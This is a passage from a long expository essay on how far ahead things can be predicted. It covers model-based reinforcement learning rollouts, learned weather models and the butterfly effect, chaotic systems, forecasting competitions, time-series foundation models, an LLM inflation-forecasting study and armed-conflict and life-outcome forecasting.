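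Direct prediction has less data to learn from. Ten years of sales records contain about 520 examples of a change from one week to the next, but only ten separate examples of a whole year. A direct forecast of December sales also leaves out October, when the agent may run out of stock and need to reorder. Predicting a whole sequence provides those intermediate results, though the model still needs enough long sequences to learn from. A rollout can make better use of limited data if the one-step model is very accurate, but direct prediction is usually safer if that model has a consistent bias.

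### Why Janner and colleagues used short rollouts

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) examines how far an agent should trust a learned model of its environment. The agents controlled simulated robots in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent collected experience of the task, trained a model on it, and used the model to generate extra practice.

Earlier methods often ran the model from the beginning of an episode, so practising the later parts of a task required long and unreliable rollouts. Janner and colleagues instead started many short rollouts from states that the agent had actually reached. The agent could then practise any part of the episode without the model having to predict everything before it. Like OpenAI Five, the agent relied on a learned value estimate for rewards beyond the end of a rollout.

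"When to Trust Your Model" calculates how much worse an agent might do in the real task than in its model. For full-length rollouts, part of this possible gap grows with the square of the effective horizon, so increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 100 makes that part about 100 times larger. Taken literally, the paper's first calculation favours not using the model at all, but it makes a pessimistic assumption about how badly the model would predict once the agent's behaviour changed. Measurements showed that models trained on more data predicted new behaviour more accurately, which justified short rollouts.

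"When to Trust Your Model" tested different lengths of model-predicted rollouts on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. The best results came from starting with one-step rollouts and gradually lengthening them to 15 steps. Using one-step rollouts throughout training kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these gave worse results than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Short rollouts still greatly reduced the experience needed for training. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the method achieved in 300,000 steps in the environment what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million.

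The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents short rollouts from real states as a practical way to limit compounding errors. But the best length depends on the model, and newer models support longer rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) made longer rollouts workable partly by training 100 models instead of five, which it describes as too few. Differences between the models' predictions show where the models are uncertain.

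In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), robot-control agents performed better with longer rollouts, up to the longest tested. The researchers had trained their model to limit compounding errors. A comparison model began to drift noticeably after 50 steps on several tasks, and by step 100 its predictions were badly corrupted in all three examples from the longest tasks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several methods reduce compounding errors but none eliminates them.

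### What better pattern recognition can remove

The expected Brier score splits into irreducible error and a part that a better forecast could remove. The same split applies to the squared error of any forecast:

expected squared error = Var(y | I) + (m − f)²

Here y is the outcome, I is the information available, m is the average outcome given that information and f is the forecast. Only the second part is reducible.

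Reducible error arises when a model is wrong or leaves out information it could have used. Learned models can reduce both kinds of mistake. A model might find that coat sales depend on the weather in the first week of October, or read every supplier's accounts, which the shop's owner has no time to do. Better pattern recognition can also correct biases that would otherwise compound in a rollout.

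It can't reduce the first part. In the shop example, this year's sales predict 12% of the variance ten years ahead, and earlier years add nothing, because this year's figure already contains everything useful in them. If a model fitted to the same sales history appears to predict 30% in a backtest, it has probably been lucky or has fitted noise.

Irreducible error depends on what information is available, however. Diebold and Kilian stress that predictability describes how useful a particular set of information is for forecasting a series. Knowing about a planning application for the bypass would improve the shop's ten-year forecast, although the shop's sales history could not reveal the plan. Better measurements similarly improve forecasts of a chaotic system because they reduce δ.

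More information often helps most at short lead times. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* tested this by forecasting growth in output and investment with indices that summarise many economic series. The indices improved forecasts at short lead times, but the study found no evidence that they made forecasts useful any further ahead.

Poor forecasts alone can't show how much of the error is irreducible, because a better model might find a pattern that everyone has missed. This also makes it hard to confirm the claim that the best human forecasters are near the limit of predictability in geopolitics.

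### Why slow trends and totals stay predictable

The total of many events can be predictable even when each event isn't, because individual surprises mostly cancel out. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers, each with an independent 5% chance of buying a coat this winter. The agent can't tell which customers will buy one, but it can expect to sell about 500 coats, with a standard deviation of only 22.

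Shocks that affect everyone don't cancel out. If a mild winter lowers every customer's chance of buying a coat to 3%, the shop will sell about 300 coats, and adding more customers won't make that forecast any more reliable. So a national total can be almost as hard to predict as a single shop's sales if the main risk is a recession.

Quantities that change slowly can also be predicted further ahead. If the shop's sales had a yearly correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.9, this year's figure would explain 82% of the variance ten years ahead instead of 12%. Chaotic systems with both fast and slow parts behave similarly. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* shows that large, slow features can stay predictable for much longer than the growth of the smallest errors would suggest.

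Lorenz used this idea in 1975 to explain how a climate forecast might succeed where a weather forecast fails. Sea surface temperature affects the weather but changes more slowly. If forecasters can predict sea temperatures for the coming season, they may be able to predict whether the season will be warmer than usual, though not the weather on a given day. Averages, too, can be predicted only so far ahead. Lorenz suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

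He also distinguished predicting what will happen from predicting what would happen under a given condition, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A model might predict the effects of a doubling well without being able to predict whether it will occur. The shop's agent could likewise estimate how much a bypass would reduce sales but be unable to predict whether the council will build one.

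## Learned models of weather and chaotic systems

Weather is probably the clearest test of whether learning from data can help predict further ahead. Forecasters find out within days how accurate they were, and learned models have to compete with physics-based models that scientists have been improving since the 1950s. Those physics-based models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Most learned weather models contain no such equations and instead use records of past weather to learn how the atmosphere changes.

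### How a learned weather model works

Most of the training data comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Observations leave gaps, and ERA5 fills them with the help of a physics-based model. From about 40 years of this data, a neural network N learns to take a single step:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t. The step, Δt, is often 6 to 24 hours (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*). To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next input, which is called a rollout.

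Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two states of the weather six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. It predicts hundreds of variables in less than a minute, on a global grid with points 0.25° apart (about 28 km at the equator). *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports that it was significantly better on 90% of 1,380 measures than the most accurate physics-based systems then in use that produce a single forecast.

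Errors can compound over 40 steps, so GraphCast's developers trained it on forecasts of up to three days as well as on single steps. Pangu-Weather, another learned model from 2023, has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and uses the longest step it can.

Training a model to minimise squared error tends to blur its forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, each with a 50% chance. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it's right and 800 if it's wrong, because it's then off by 20 mm in both towns. Its average error is 400. A forecast of 10 mm in both towns always has an error of 200, even though that outcome won't happen. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) cites several studies in which models trained on squared error smoothed their forecasts at longer lead times for this reason.

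GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, avoids much of the blurring by generating many possible forecasts. At each step, it turns random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later, guided by the two previous states. Different noise gives a different forecast. If 30 of 50 forecasts have rain in a town on Thursday, the estimated probability of rain is 60%.

### Gains in days of lead time

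ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model in February 2025. In July it added a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time, up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has 5% to 15% lower errors than the physics-based model for most variables. For rain and snow, AIFS can forecast up to one day further ahead with the same accuracy.

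The lead time gained from a smaller error depends on how quickly errors grow. If they grew by 15% a day, for example, a model with errors 5% lower than another's would reach the same error about 0.4 days later, and one with errors 15% lower about 1.2 days later. So a reduction in error that looks large may extend a useful forecast by only a day.

AIFS also predicts the positions and tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better than the physics-based model, but tends to underestimate their strength. Anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs to know both where a cyclone will go and how strong it will be. *AICON* (2026) describes another global learned model in operational use.

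In May 2026 ECMWF replaced AIFS with a second version, which also predicts waves and snow cover. ECMWF reports a three-day improvement in skill over the old version for some variables in the stratosphere, where the old version had less information. This improvement does not measure skill at predicting day-to-day weather on the ground.

These models still need physics-based forecasting. ERA5 depends on a physics-based model, and so do the estimates of current weather from which AIFS starts. The comparison shows that learning from data can improve predictions of next week's weather from today's, but not that a learned model could have done this without several decades of physics-based work on the data.

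### Tiny errors in learned models

Better measurements can extend a forecast, as well as better models. Zhang and colleagues (2019) used very detailed physics-based simulations to estimate by how much. Outside the tropics, forecasts of day-to-day weather were useful for about 10 days, and cutting the error in the starting state to a tenth extended this to about 15. The formula for exponential error growth gives the same gain if errors double every day and a half. Under that formula, reducing the starting error further would always extend the forecast, but the simulations suggested a limit that even nearly perfect measurements couldn't move.

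Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather has such a limit. They compared it with ICON, a physics-based model, by starting five forecasts in each from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. The differences were either as large as forecasters' real uncertainty about the weather that day or a thousand times smaller.

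When the differences in starting conditions were realistic, the forecasts drifted apart at a similar rate in the two models. When the differences were tiny, ICON's forecasts separated extremely fast in the first few hours, as Lorenz argued they would, while Pangu-Weather's separated hardly any faster than they had with realistic differences. After three days, the variance between Pangu-Weather's wind forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If the real atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

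In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig ran six learned models from the same date, varied the size of the starting differences, and measured how long the forecasts took to drift a set distance apart. As the starting differences shrank, this time levelled off at about 12 to 13 days in ICON but never levelled off in Pangu-Weather or a larger model called Aurora.

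GraphCast seemed to have a limit on how far ahead it could predict, but the limit was about 15 days on a graphics chip and 17 days on an ordinary processor, so it can't be a property of the atmosphere. The graphics chip's less precise arithmetic added small random errors, which then grew. In two other models, switching to an ordinary processor eliminated both this random noise and the fast early growth in errors.

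Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, studied four models that generate many forecasts, including GenCast and the ensemble version of AIFS. In all four, differences between forecasts spread from small weather features to larger ones over time, as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale differences.

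The evidence for that last finding is weaker than it sounds. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the models started with differences that were already as large as they could get, so they could not show fast growth. Only NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines learned parts with physical equations, started with much smaller differences, and these did not grow as expected. Chen and colleagues also used the same starting date as Selz and Craig, so all these results come from one weather situation.

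The missing error growth may not matter much for everyday forecasting. Selz and Craig estimate that it becomes the main source of error only when uncertainty about the starting state falls to about a tenth of its present level. Until then, as Durran and Weyn noted, errors in large features matter more, and learned models handle those fairly well. The missing growth matters more to researchers who want to use learned models to study how predictable the atmosphere is.

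### Why leaving out detail helps

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that learned models are accurate for the same reason that they lack the butterfly effect. The ERA5 data they are trained on leaves out small, fast features such as individual clouds. A model can learn the average effect of these features on larger weather systems without predicting the features themselves, so it avoids the errors that would spread from them.

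The researchers tested this on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that behaves somewhat like the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different versions of the data. Some versions included all the variables and others only the slow ones, and the time between samples also varied.

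Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Small errors grew about eight times more slowly in them than in the true system. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step showed something close to a butterfly effect, but their errors in predicting the slow variables were about seven times larger.

The pattern also appeared in Pangu-Weather. Forecasts made entirely with 24-hour steps were useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for 1-hour steps, and only the 1-hour version showed rapid early error growth. The difference could instead come from the number of steps, since the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many and its errors have more chances to compound. The Lorenz 96 experiment separates the two explanations better, because networks that saw only the slow variables generally showed no butterfly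 effect even with the shortest steps.

The same researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Physical equations fail at this almost at once, because friction and mixing erase information, and trying to reverse them makes small errors grow explosively. A learned model reconstructed past weather usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a similar model running forwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject the conclusion that the networks learned only sequences of weather patterns and not the underlying physics, partly because other tests have found that such models learn real features of atmospheric dynamics.

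None of this makes the real atmosphere more predictable. If measurements became much more accurate, a learned model that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect would probably produce overconfident forecasts for distant days.

### Skill past 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, asked whether there was any starting state from which GraphCast would have predicted the following weeks well. They began with ERA5's estimate of the weather, ran GraphCast forwards, and compared the result with what actually happened. They then changed the starting state to reduce the error:

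new x = x − η ∂L/∂x

Here x is the starting state, L is the total error of the forecast and η sets the size of each change. The derivative ∂L/∂x describes how the error would respond to a small change in each number in the starting state. This calculation is much faster with learned models than with physics-based ones. Vonich and Hakim repeated it many times, beginning with two-day forecasts and gradually lengthening them.

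They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. Fitting the starting states to the next 14 days of weather cut squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these starting times, they extended the fit to 32 days. Forecasts are commonly considered useful while their predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. By this test, forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5 km up stayed useful for 27.5 days. They remained significantly better than the unadjusted forecasts until day 33.

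But the researchers used the weather of the following 32 days to choose the starting state, so nobody could have made these predictions in advance. The adjusted starting state might be closer to the atmosphere's true state than the original estimate was, or it might only compensate for faults in the model.

The 14-day fits offer a partial check, since the researchers made them without using the weather after day 14. These forecasts stayed more accurate than the unadjusted ones until about day 30. This later accuracy doesn't show that the information was available at the start, because a forecast that has closely matched the real weather for two weeks should predict the next ten days well, just as a new forecast made on day 14 would.

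Vonich and Hakim tested whether the adjustments had corrected errors in ERA5 or faults in GraphCast. The adjusted starting states cut Pangu-Weather's four-day forecast error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. If the adjustments had only corrected ERA5, they should have helped both models by similar amounts. The test puts Pangu-Weather at a slight disadvantage because it uses only one of GraphCast's two starting states and lacks some of its variables, but the gap is large.

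*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a later study, weakened the case further. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state unchanged and made small adjustments to GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting dates. The table shows how much each kind of adjustment reduced GraphCast's squared error over ten days.

| What the researchers adjusted | Average reduction in error |
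|---|---|
| Starting state | 79% |
| Model, one adjustment for all ten days | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model, a separate adjustment for each day | 87% |

Adjusting the model worked about as well as adjusting the starting state, so we can't tell from a good fit which of them was wrong. A model adjusted separately for each day of one forecast has probably learned some chance features of that forecast. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that this makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain.

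They also tried to separate the two kinds of error by using Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise adjusted only GraphCast. Starting states found this way reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21%, compared with 14% without the check, but the reduction in GraphCast's error from the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. Most of the original gain didn't carry over to a second model, and some of the gain that did may come from compensating for faults that both models share.

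Vonich and Hakim argue more broadly that the most natural explanation for a starting state that leads to a month of accurate forecasts is that the atmosphere is predictable for at least that long at large scales. On this view, errors in small features only weakly affect large ones, and learned models lose little by leaving the small features out. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question because the learned ones behave so inconsistently.

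Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, the extra range would be hard to use. Small differences in GraphCast double about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, a difference grows by a factor of about 134 million over 27 days, so the starting state has to be extremely precise. Vonich and Hakim needed more precise arithmetic to fit periods longer than 14 days, and no real measurement of the atmosphere comes close to that precision. They know of no way to find such starting states in real time.

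### Weeks and seasons ahead

Beyond about two weeks, forecasters mostly predict averages over a week or a season rather than the weather on a given day. ECMWF runs a competition for such forecasts, the AI Weather Quest. Teams predict temperature, air pressure and rain or snow for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each place, they divide the range of past weather into fifths and give the probability that the forecast week will fall into each.

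The competition scores these forecasts with the ranked probability score, which adds up squared errors in the cumulative probabilities:

RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Here Fₖ is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in the lowest k fifths, and Oₖ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The competition measures skill against a forecast based only on past averages, which gives every fifth a 20% chance.

Suppose a team expects a warm week and assigns probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% to the five categories, from coldest to warmest. If the week falls in the warmest fifth, the team's forecast scores 0.77 and a forecast based on past averages scores 1.20, which gives the team a skill of 0.36. If the week falls in the coldest fifth, the team's forecast scores 1.77 and its skill is −0.47. A team does well only if its cautious forecasts are right often enough to make up for the weeks when they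 are wrong.

Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Weather Quest* that such forecasts are difficult because the starting weather has lost most of its influence by then, and slower influences such as sea temperature are of limited help. ECMWF found that more teams beat the past averages as the competition's first year went on. Some of the improvement may have come from easier weather, because the periods covered different seasons.

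Several of the successful entries used machine learning to correct the biases of physics-based forecasts, and combining different models also helped. At this range, machine learning seems to add most when combined with physics-based models. Beating past averages is easier than predicting individual storms, but it can still be useful to a farmer or an electricity company.

Forecasts several months ahead depend heavily on El Niño, an occasional warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cold counterpart, La Niña. ECMWF's seasonal forecasts had only modest skill in 2025, partly because neither was strong that year. El Niño is predictable much further ahead than the weather because the ocean changes slowly.

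Ham, Kim and Luo (2019) trained a neural network to predict El Niño. Ocean records contain too few El Niños to train such a network, so they first trained it on simulations from climate models and then on reconstructed observations from 1871 to 1973. On data from 1984 to 2017, its predictions had skill about a year and a half ahead and were more accurate than those of physics-based systems. This is one of the longest lead times at which a learned model has outperformed a physics-based one. But the test period contains only about ten El Niños, so a few lucky or unlucky predictions could change the result considerably.

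### Small chaotic systems

Researchers also test learned models on chaotic systems with known equations, where they can generate as much data as they like. They usually measure lead time in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

Pathak and colleagues (2018) used a network with fixed random connections and trained only its final output. Without being given the equations, the network predicted a chaotic system resembling a flickering flame front for about eight Lyapunov times. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems. Large general-purpose networks did best, and some of their predictions stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. When training data was scarce, methods that included some physics did better.

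The formula for predictability time suggests why such results won't carry over to the real world. Over 24 Lyapunov times, a small error grows by a factor of e²⁴, or about 26 billion. A forecast can stay accurate that long only if its starting data is almost perfect, as it can be in a computer simulation. With a measurement error of 0.1% and a tolerance of 10%, even a perfect model would stay accurate for only 4.6 Lyapunov times.

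The networks in these comparisons learned each system separately. Panda, a 2025 model by Gilpin and colleagues, was instead trained on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems and could then predict new ones from a short sample of their behaviour. It appears to have learned how chaotic systems work in general. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) found that many other pretrained forecasting models often succeeded by a simpler method. They searched the sample for an earlier stretch that resembled the most recent one and repeated what had come next. A program that only copied in this way predicted many systems better than leading pretrained models, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

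Copying from past states works when a system often returns close to where it has been before. How often that happens depends on how many independent directions the system can move in. Finding an earlier state that matches within 10% of the range in every direction takes very roughly 10^d past states, where d is the number of directions. That is 100 states for two directions and 10^30 for 30.

Meteorologists once tried to forecast by looking for past days that resembled the present one. Lorenz was sceptical that this could work, and one later estimate was that it would require 10³⁰ years of weather data. Learned weather models work with about 40 years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest several reasons why this is enough, besides the missing detail in the training data. A neural network learns a smooth rule that applies between its training examples, so it doesn't need a past day that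 closely matches the present one. It can also use what it learned from a storm in one region to predict a similar storm in another. Learned models still have trouble with unprecedented extremes, such as a tropical cyclone stronger than any in their training data.

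## Learned models of economic series, conflict and human lives

Weather models learn from detailed records of a system whose physical laws stay the same. Nobody has comparable equations for economies, wars or families. Records of these are usually shorter, and people can react to the forecasts. Learned models have had mixed results in these areas, and very simple forecasts are often hard to beat.

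### Forecasting competitions

In the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, teams forecast the same data with whatever methods they like. M4, held in 2018, used 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. Teams forecast yearly series six years ahead, monthly series 18 months ahead and hourly series two days ahead. The winning entry combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an older method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. The entry was nearly 10% more accurate than a benchmark that averaged three kinds of exponential smoothing. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that benchmark.

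Machine learning did much better in the 2020 M5 competition, in which teams forecast daily sales at Walmart shops up to 28 days ahead. The winner's error was about 22% lower than the best simple benchmark's. Sales of Walmart's products are related, so a model could use what it learned from one product to forecast another. Even so, only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the benchmark.

Teams in the M6 competition, which began in 2022, forecast how 100 shares and investment funds would rank against each other over the next four weeks. Fewer than a quarter of the teams did better than a forecast that gave each asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth of the ranking, and the best team beat it by only about 2%. If investors can see that a share is likely to rise, they buy it at once, which raises the price and removes the predictable gain.

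### Linear models at long horizons

The transformer, the network design behind most language models, also became popular for forecasting hundreds of steps ahead. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared several transformers with models that were little more than

ŷ = Wx

Here x is a list of recent values, ŷ is the list of forecasts and W is a table of weights fitted to past data. The model computes each forecast as a weighted sum of the recent values, without using its earlier forecasts as input.

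On nine datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates, these linear models beat the transformers in almost every test, often by 20% to 50%. For exchange rates, repeating the last known value also beat the transformers. The longest forecasts in most datasets were 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data. Much of what can be predicted that far ahead is a trend or a daily or weekly cycle. A weighted sum can capture these patterns, while a more flexible model can more easily fit noise.

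Nie and colleagues (2023) soon beat the linear models with a transformer that reads neighbouring values in groups, called patches, so not all transformers shared the weakness. Many later general forecasting models also use patches.

### Models pretrained on many series

Zeng and colleagues trained each model on earlier data from the series it had to forecast. A shop with only six weeks of sales records has too little data for that. Time-series foundation models instead learn from billions of values from many sources, such as electricity meters, websites and shops. Such a model can forecast the shop's later sales from those six weeks of records without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

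Series come in different units, so the models first rescale them. Amazon's Chronos (2024) divides each series by the average size of its values, rounds every value to one of about 4,000 levels and treats the levels like words. It then predicts the next level, appends it to the series and repeats. Google's TimesFM (2024) reads 32 values at a time and predicts the next 128, so a 720-step forecast takes six predictions instead of 720 and errors have fewer chances to compound. The first version of Salesforce's Moirai (2024) predicts the whole forecast period at once.

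Some models also receive worked examples before forecasting. The model in *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) receives earlier stretches of the series, each split into a history and the values that followed.

*GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced a benchmark for these models with over 144,000 series from seven fields, including energy, sales and healthcare. According to *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025), the benchmark has short, medium and long forecasts, defined by their number of steps. The time a forecast covers depends on the interval between values in the series.

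| Range | Steps | One value every 10 seconds | One value an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6–48 | 1–8 minutes | 6–48 hours |
| Medium | 480–600 | 80–100 minutes | 20–25 days |
| Long | 720–900 | 2–2.5 hours | 30–37.5 days |

Forecast length is measured in time steps, so a six-step forecast of yearly data counts as short even though it covers six years. A model that does well on long forecasts may therefore never have predicted more than a few weeks ahead.

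Researchers commonly report two scores on this benchmark. For forecasts that give a single number, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is

MASE = average |y − f| / average |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|

The top of the fraction is the average error of the forecasts. The bottom is how much the series typically changed in the past from one season to the next, such as from one Monday to the following Monday. The length of the season is m. For forecasts that give probabilities, researchers use the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the score used in the AI Weather Quest from five categories to every possible value.

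The leading models are now very close in accuracy. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compares a plain transformer with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1. On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, the plain transformer scored within about 2% of all three, a difference too small to be statistically significant. On TIME, a newer benchmark which contained none of the plain transformer's training data, it matched Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 and had about 4% lower error than Timer-S1. A more elaborate design therefore seems to add little accuracy at present.

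These overall scores combine forecasts of minutes with forecasts of years, so they can't show how quickly accuracy falls with lead time.

### Inflation forecasts by a language model

A language model is trained on writing about the economy as well as past figures, so it might anticipate changes that the figures alone don't reveal. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, the researchers asked it for the US inflation rate in the current month and each of the next 12 months. Nobody knew these rates yet, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

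They also ran a backtest in October 2025, telling the same model to imagine it was a date between January 2019 and April 2024 and to ignore anything it had learned about later events. The table compares its estimates for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points of inflation.

| Test | GPT-4 Turbo, typical error | Cleveland Fed, typical error | GPT-4 Turbo, wrong direction | Cleveland Fed, wrong direction |
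|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, before the knowledge cutoff | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| Backtest, after the knowledge cutoff | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| Real forecasts | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

Inflation was more stable in the later periods, so the two forecasters' errors are best compared within each row. Before the cutoff, GPT-4 Turbo's squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's. In the real forecasts, it was 7.3 times the Fed's, and the model was wrong more often than right about whether inflation would rise or fall.

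Memory probably explains much of the difference. When Alam and colleagues told the model that it was May 2021, instructed it to ignore later events and asked what inflation would be a year later, 17.5% of its answers were 8.6%. Inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, but it was 8.53% in May 2022, so the instruction evidently didn't always work.

The study provides less evidence about longer lead times. Only the forecasts made in May and June 2024 reached 12 months ahead within the period studied, too few to measure accuracy. The forecasts for all 12 months ahead barely changed over the year, whatever inflation did. A flat forecast can be sensible a year ahead, when the long-run average may be the best guess, but a forecast for next month should respond to this month's news. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access, and when the researchers gave it search results, its forecasts changed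 more but didn't necessarily become more accurate.

These results are for an old model, so they don't show how well current ones perform. Alam and colleagues warn that backtests of TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos could also mislead, because a model can seem to forecast a period that was in its training data if users don't know what the data contained. GIFT-Eval tries to prevent this by providing a training set of about 230 billion values that excludes its test data.

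### Armed conflict up to three years ahead

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), has published forecasts of armed conflict every month since July 2018. Each forecast covers the next 36 months, for whole countries and for squares of about 55 by 55 km. ViEWS is one of the few systems that publish forecasts for individual months that far ahead.

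*ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that forecasts conflict up to 36 months ahead. The researchers train a separate version of each model for each lead time, so most forecasts come directly from current data and not from a chain of monthly predictions. Some models use the history of violence, protests or coups, and others use slower-changing conditions such as poverty and political institutions. For countries, the system combines 16 models, giving more weight to those that predicted best, to estimate the probability that at least 25 people will die in battle in a given month.

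The researchers measure accuracy by precision, the share of warnings that are followed by conflict, and recall, the share of conflicts that the system warned about. A lower threshold for warnings catches more conflicts but produces more false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate of conflict.

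In tests on African conflicts from 2016 to 2018, this score generally fell as lead time grew. Removing the models based on recent violence, or on all the data together, worsened the forecasts most at one and six months ahead, while at 36 months the most important model used social and economic conditions. Hegre and colleagues also checked the forecasts they had published since 2018 and found them about as accurate as their earlier tests had suggested, although they could check only one forecast at 18 months ahead, compared with 18 at one month.

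Since 2022, ViEWS has also predicted the number of deaths. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities in armed conflict* (2022) explains that in high-risk countries its predictions tend to fall with lead time because the model becomes less certain, even if the violence isn't likely to ease. Suppose a war kills 500 people a month and has a 40% chance of continuing in three years. The average forecast is 200 deaths a month, although 500 and zero are each more likely than 200.

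In a test for Nigeria using data up to December 2017, the model predicted slightly too many deaths overall three, six and twelve months ahead. It predicted too few 36 months ahead, because violence peaked in December 2020 with nearly 400 deaths.

Past conflict explains about 90% of the variation in the model's predictions, so it is unclear how much the model improves on assuming that nothing will change. When Hegre and colleagues counted any month with at least one battle death as conflict, their new system's average Brier score over all 36 lead times was 0.075, down from 0.097 for the 2019 version. But a forecast that each country would stay at war or at peace would also score 0.075 if it were right 92.5% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the improvement over the 2019 version how much better either version is than assuming no change.

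Teams in a later ViEWS competition predicted changes in the number of deaths, so assuming no change meant forecasting zero. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that models predicted these changes better than a baseline model several months ahead, though there is probably a limit to how accurate they can be. This is evidence of some skill over months, but it doesn't establish a gain at three years.

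*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) sets several simple forecasts for teams to beat. One repeats the latest number of deaths, and another always predicts zero. A third treats a country's last 12 monthly totals as 12 equally likely outcomes, so it reflects how much the violence has varied recently.

Papers on newer models report further improvements. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports the best results so far, but only in a backtest on the last three years of data up to 2019. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses the published ViEWS forecasts as its benchmark and predicts only six months ahead, on the grounds that 12 months is probably too far to predict how violence will develop. That limit is a judgement, and the model wasn't tested beyond six months.

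PRIO expects Ukraine, Sudan and Nigeria, which were all already in conflict, to be among the places with the most battle deaths in 2026. A forecast like this can help aid agencies plan, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct warning about a country at peace.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

A forecast about one person can't average out individual circumstances the way a national total does. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge to find out how predictable a life is, and reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

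Participants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers gave them these outcomes for half of the families and scored their final predictions on families whose outcomes they hadn't seen. Having some of the outcomes to learn from made the task easier than a real forecast made when the children were nine, because no results from age 15 would have existed then.

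The organisers measured accuracy with R², which is skill in squared error compared with always predicting the average outcome in the training data.

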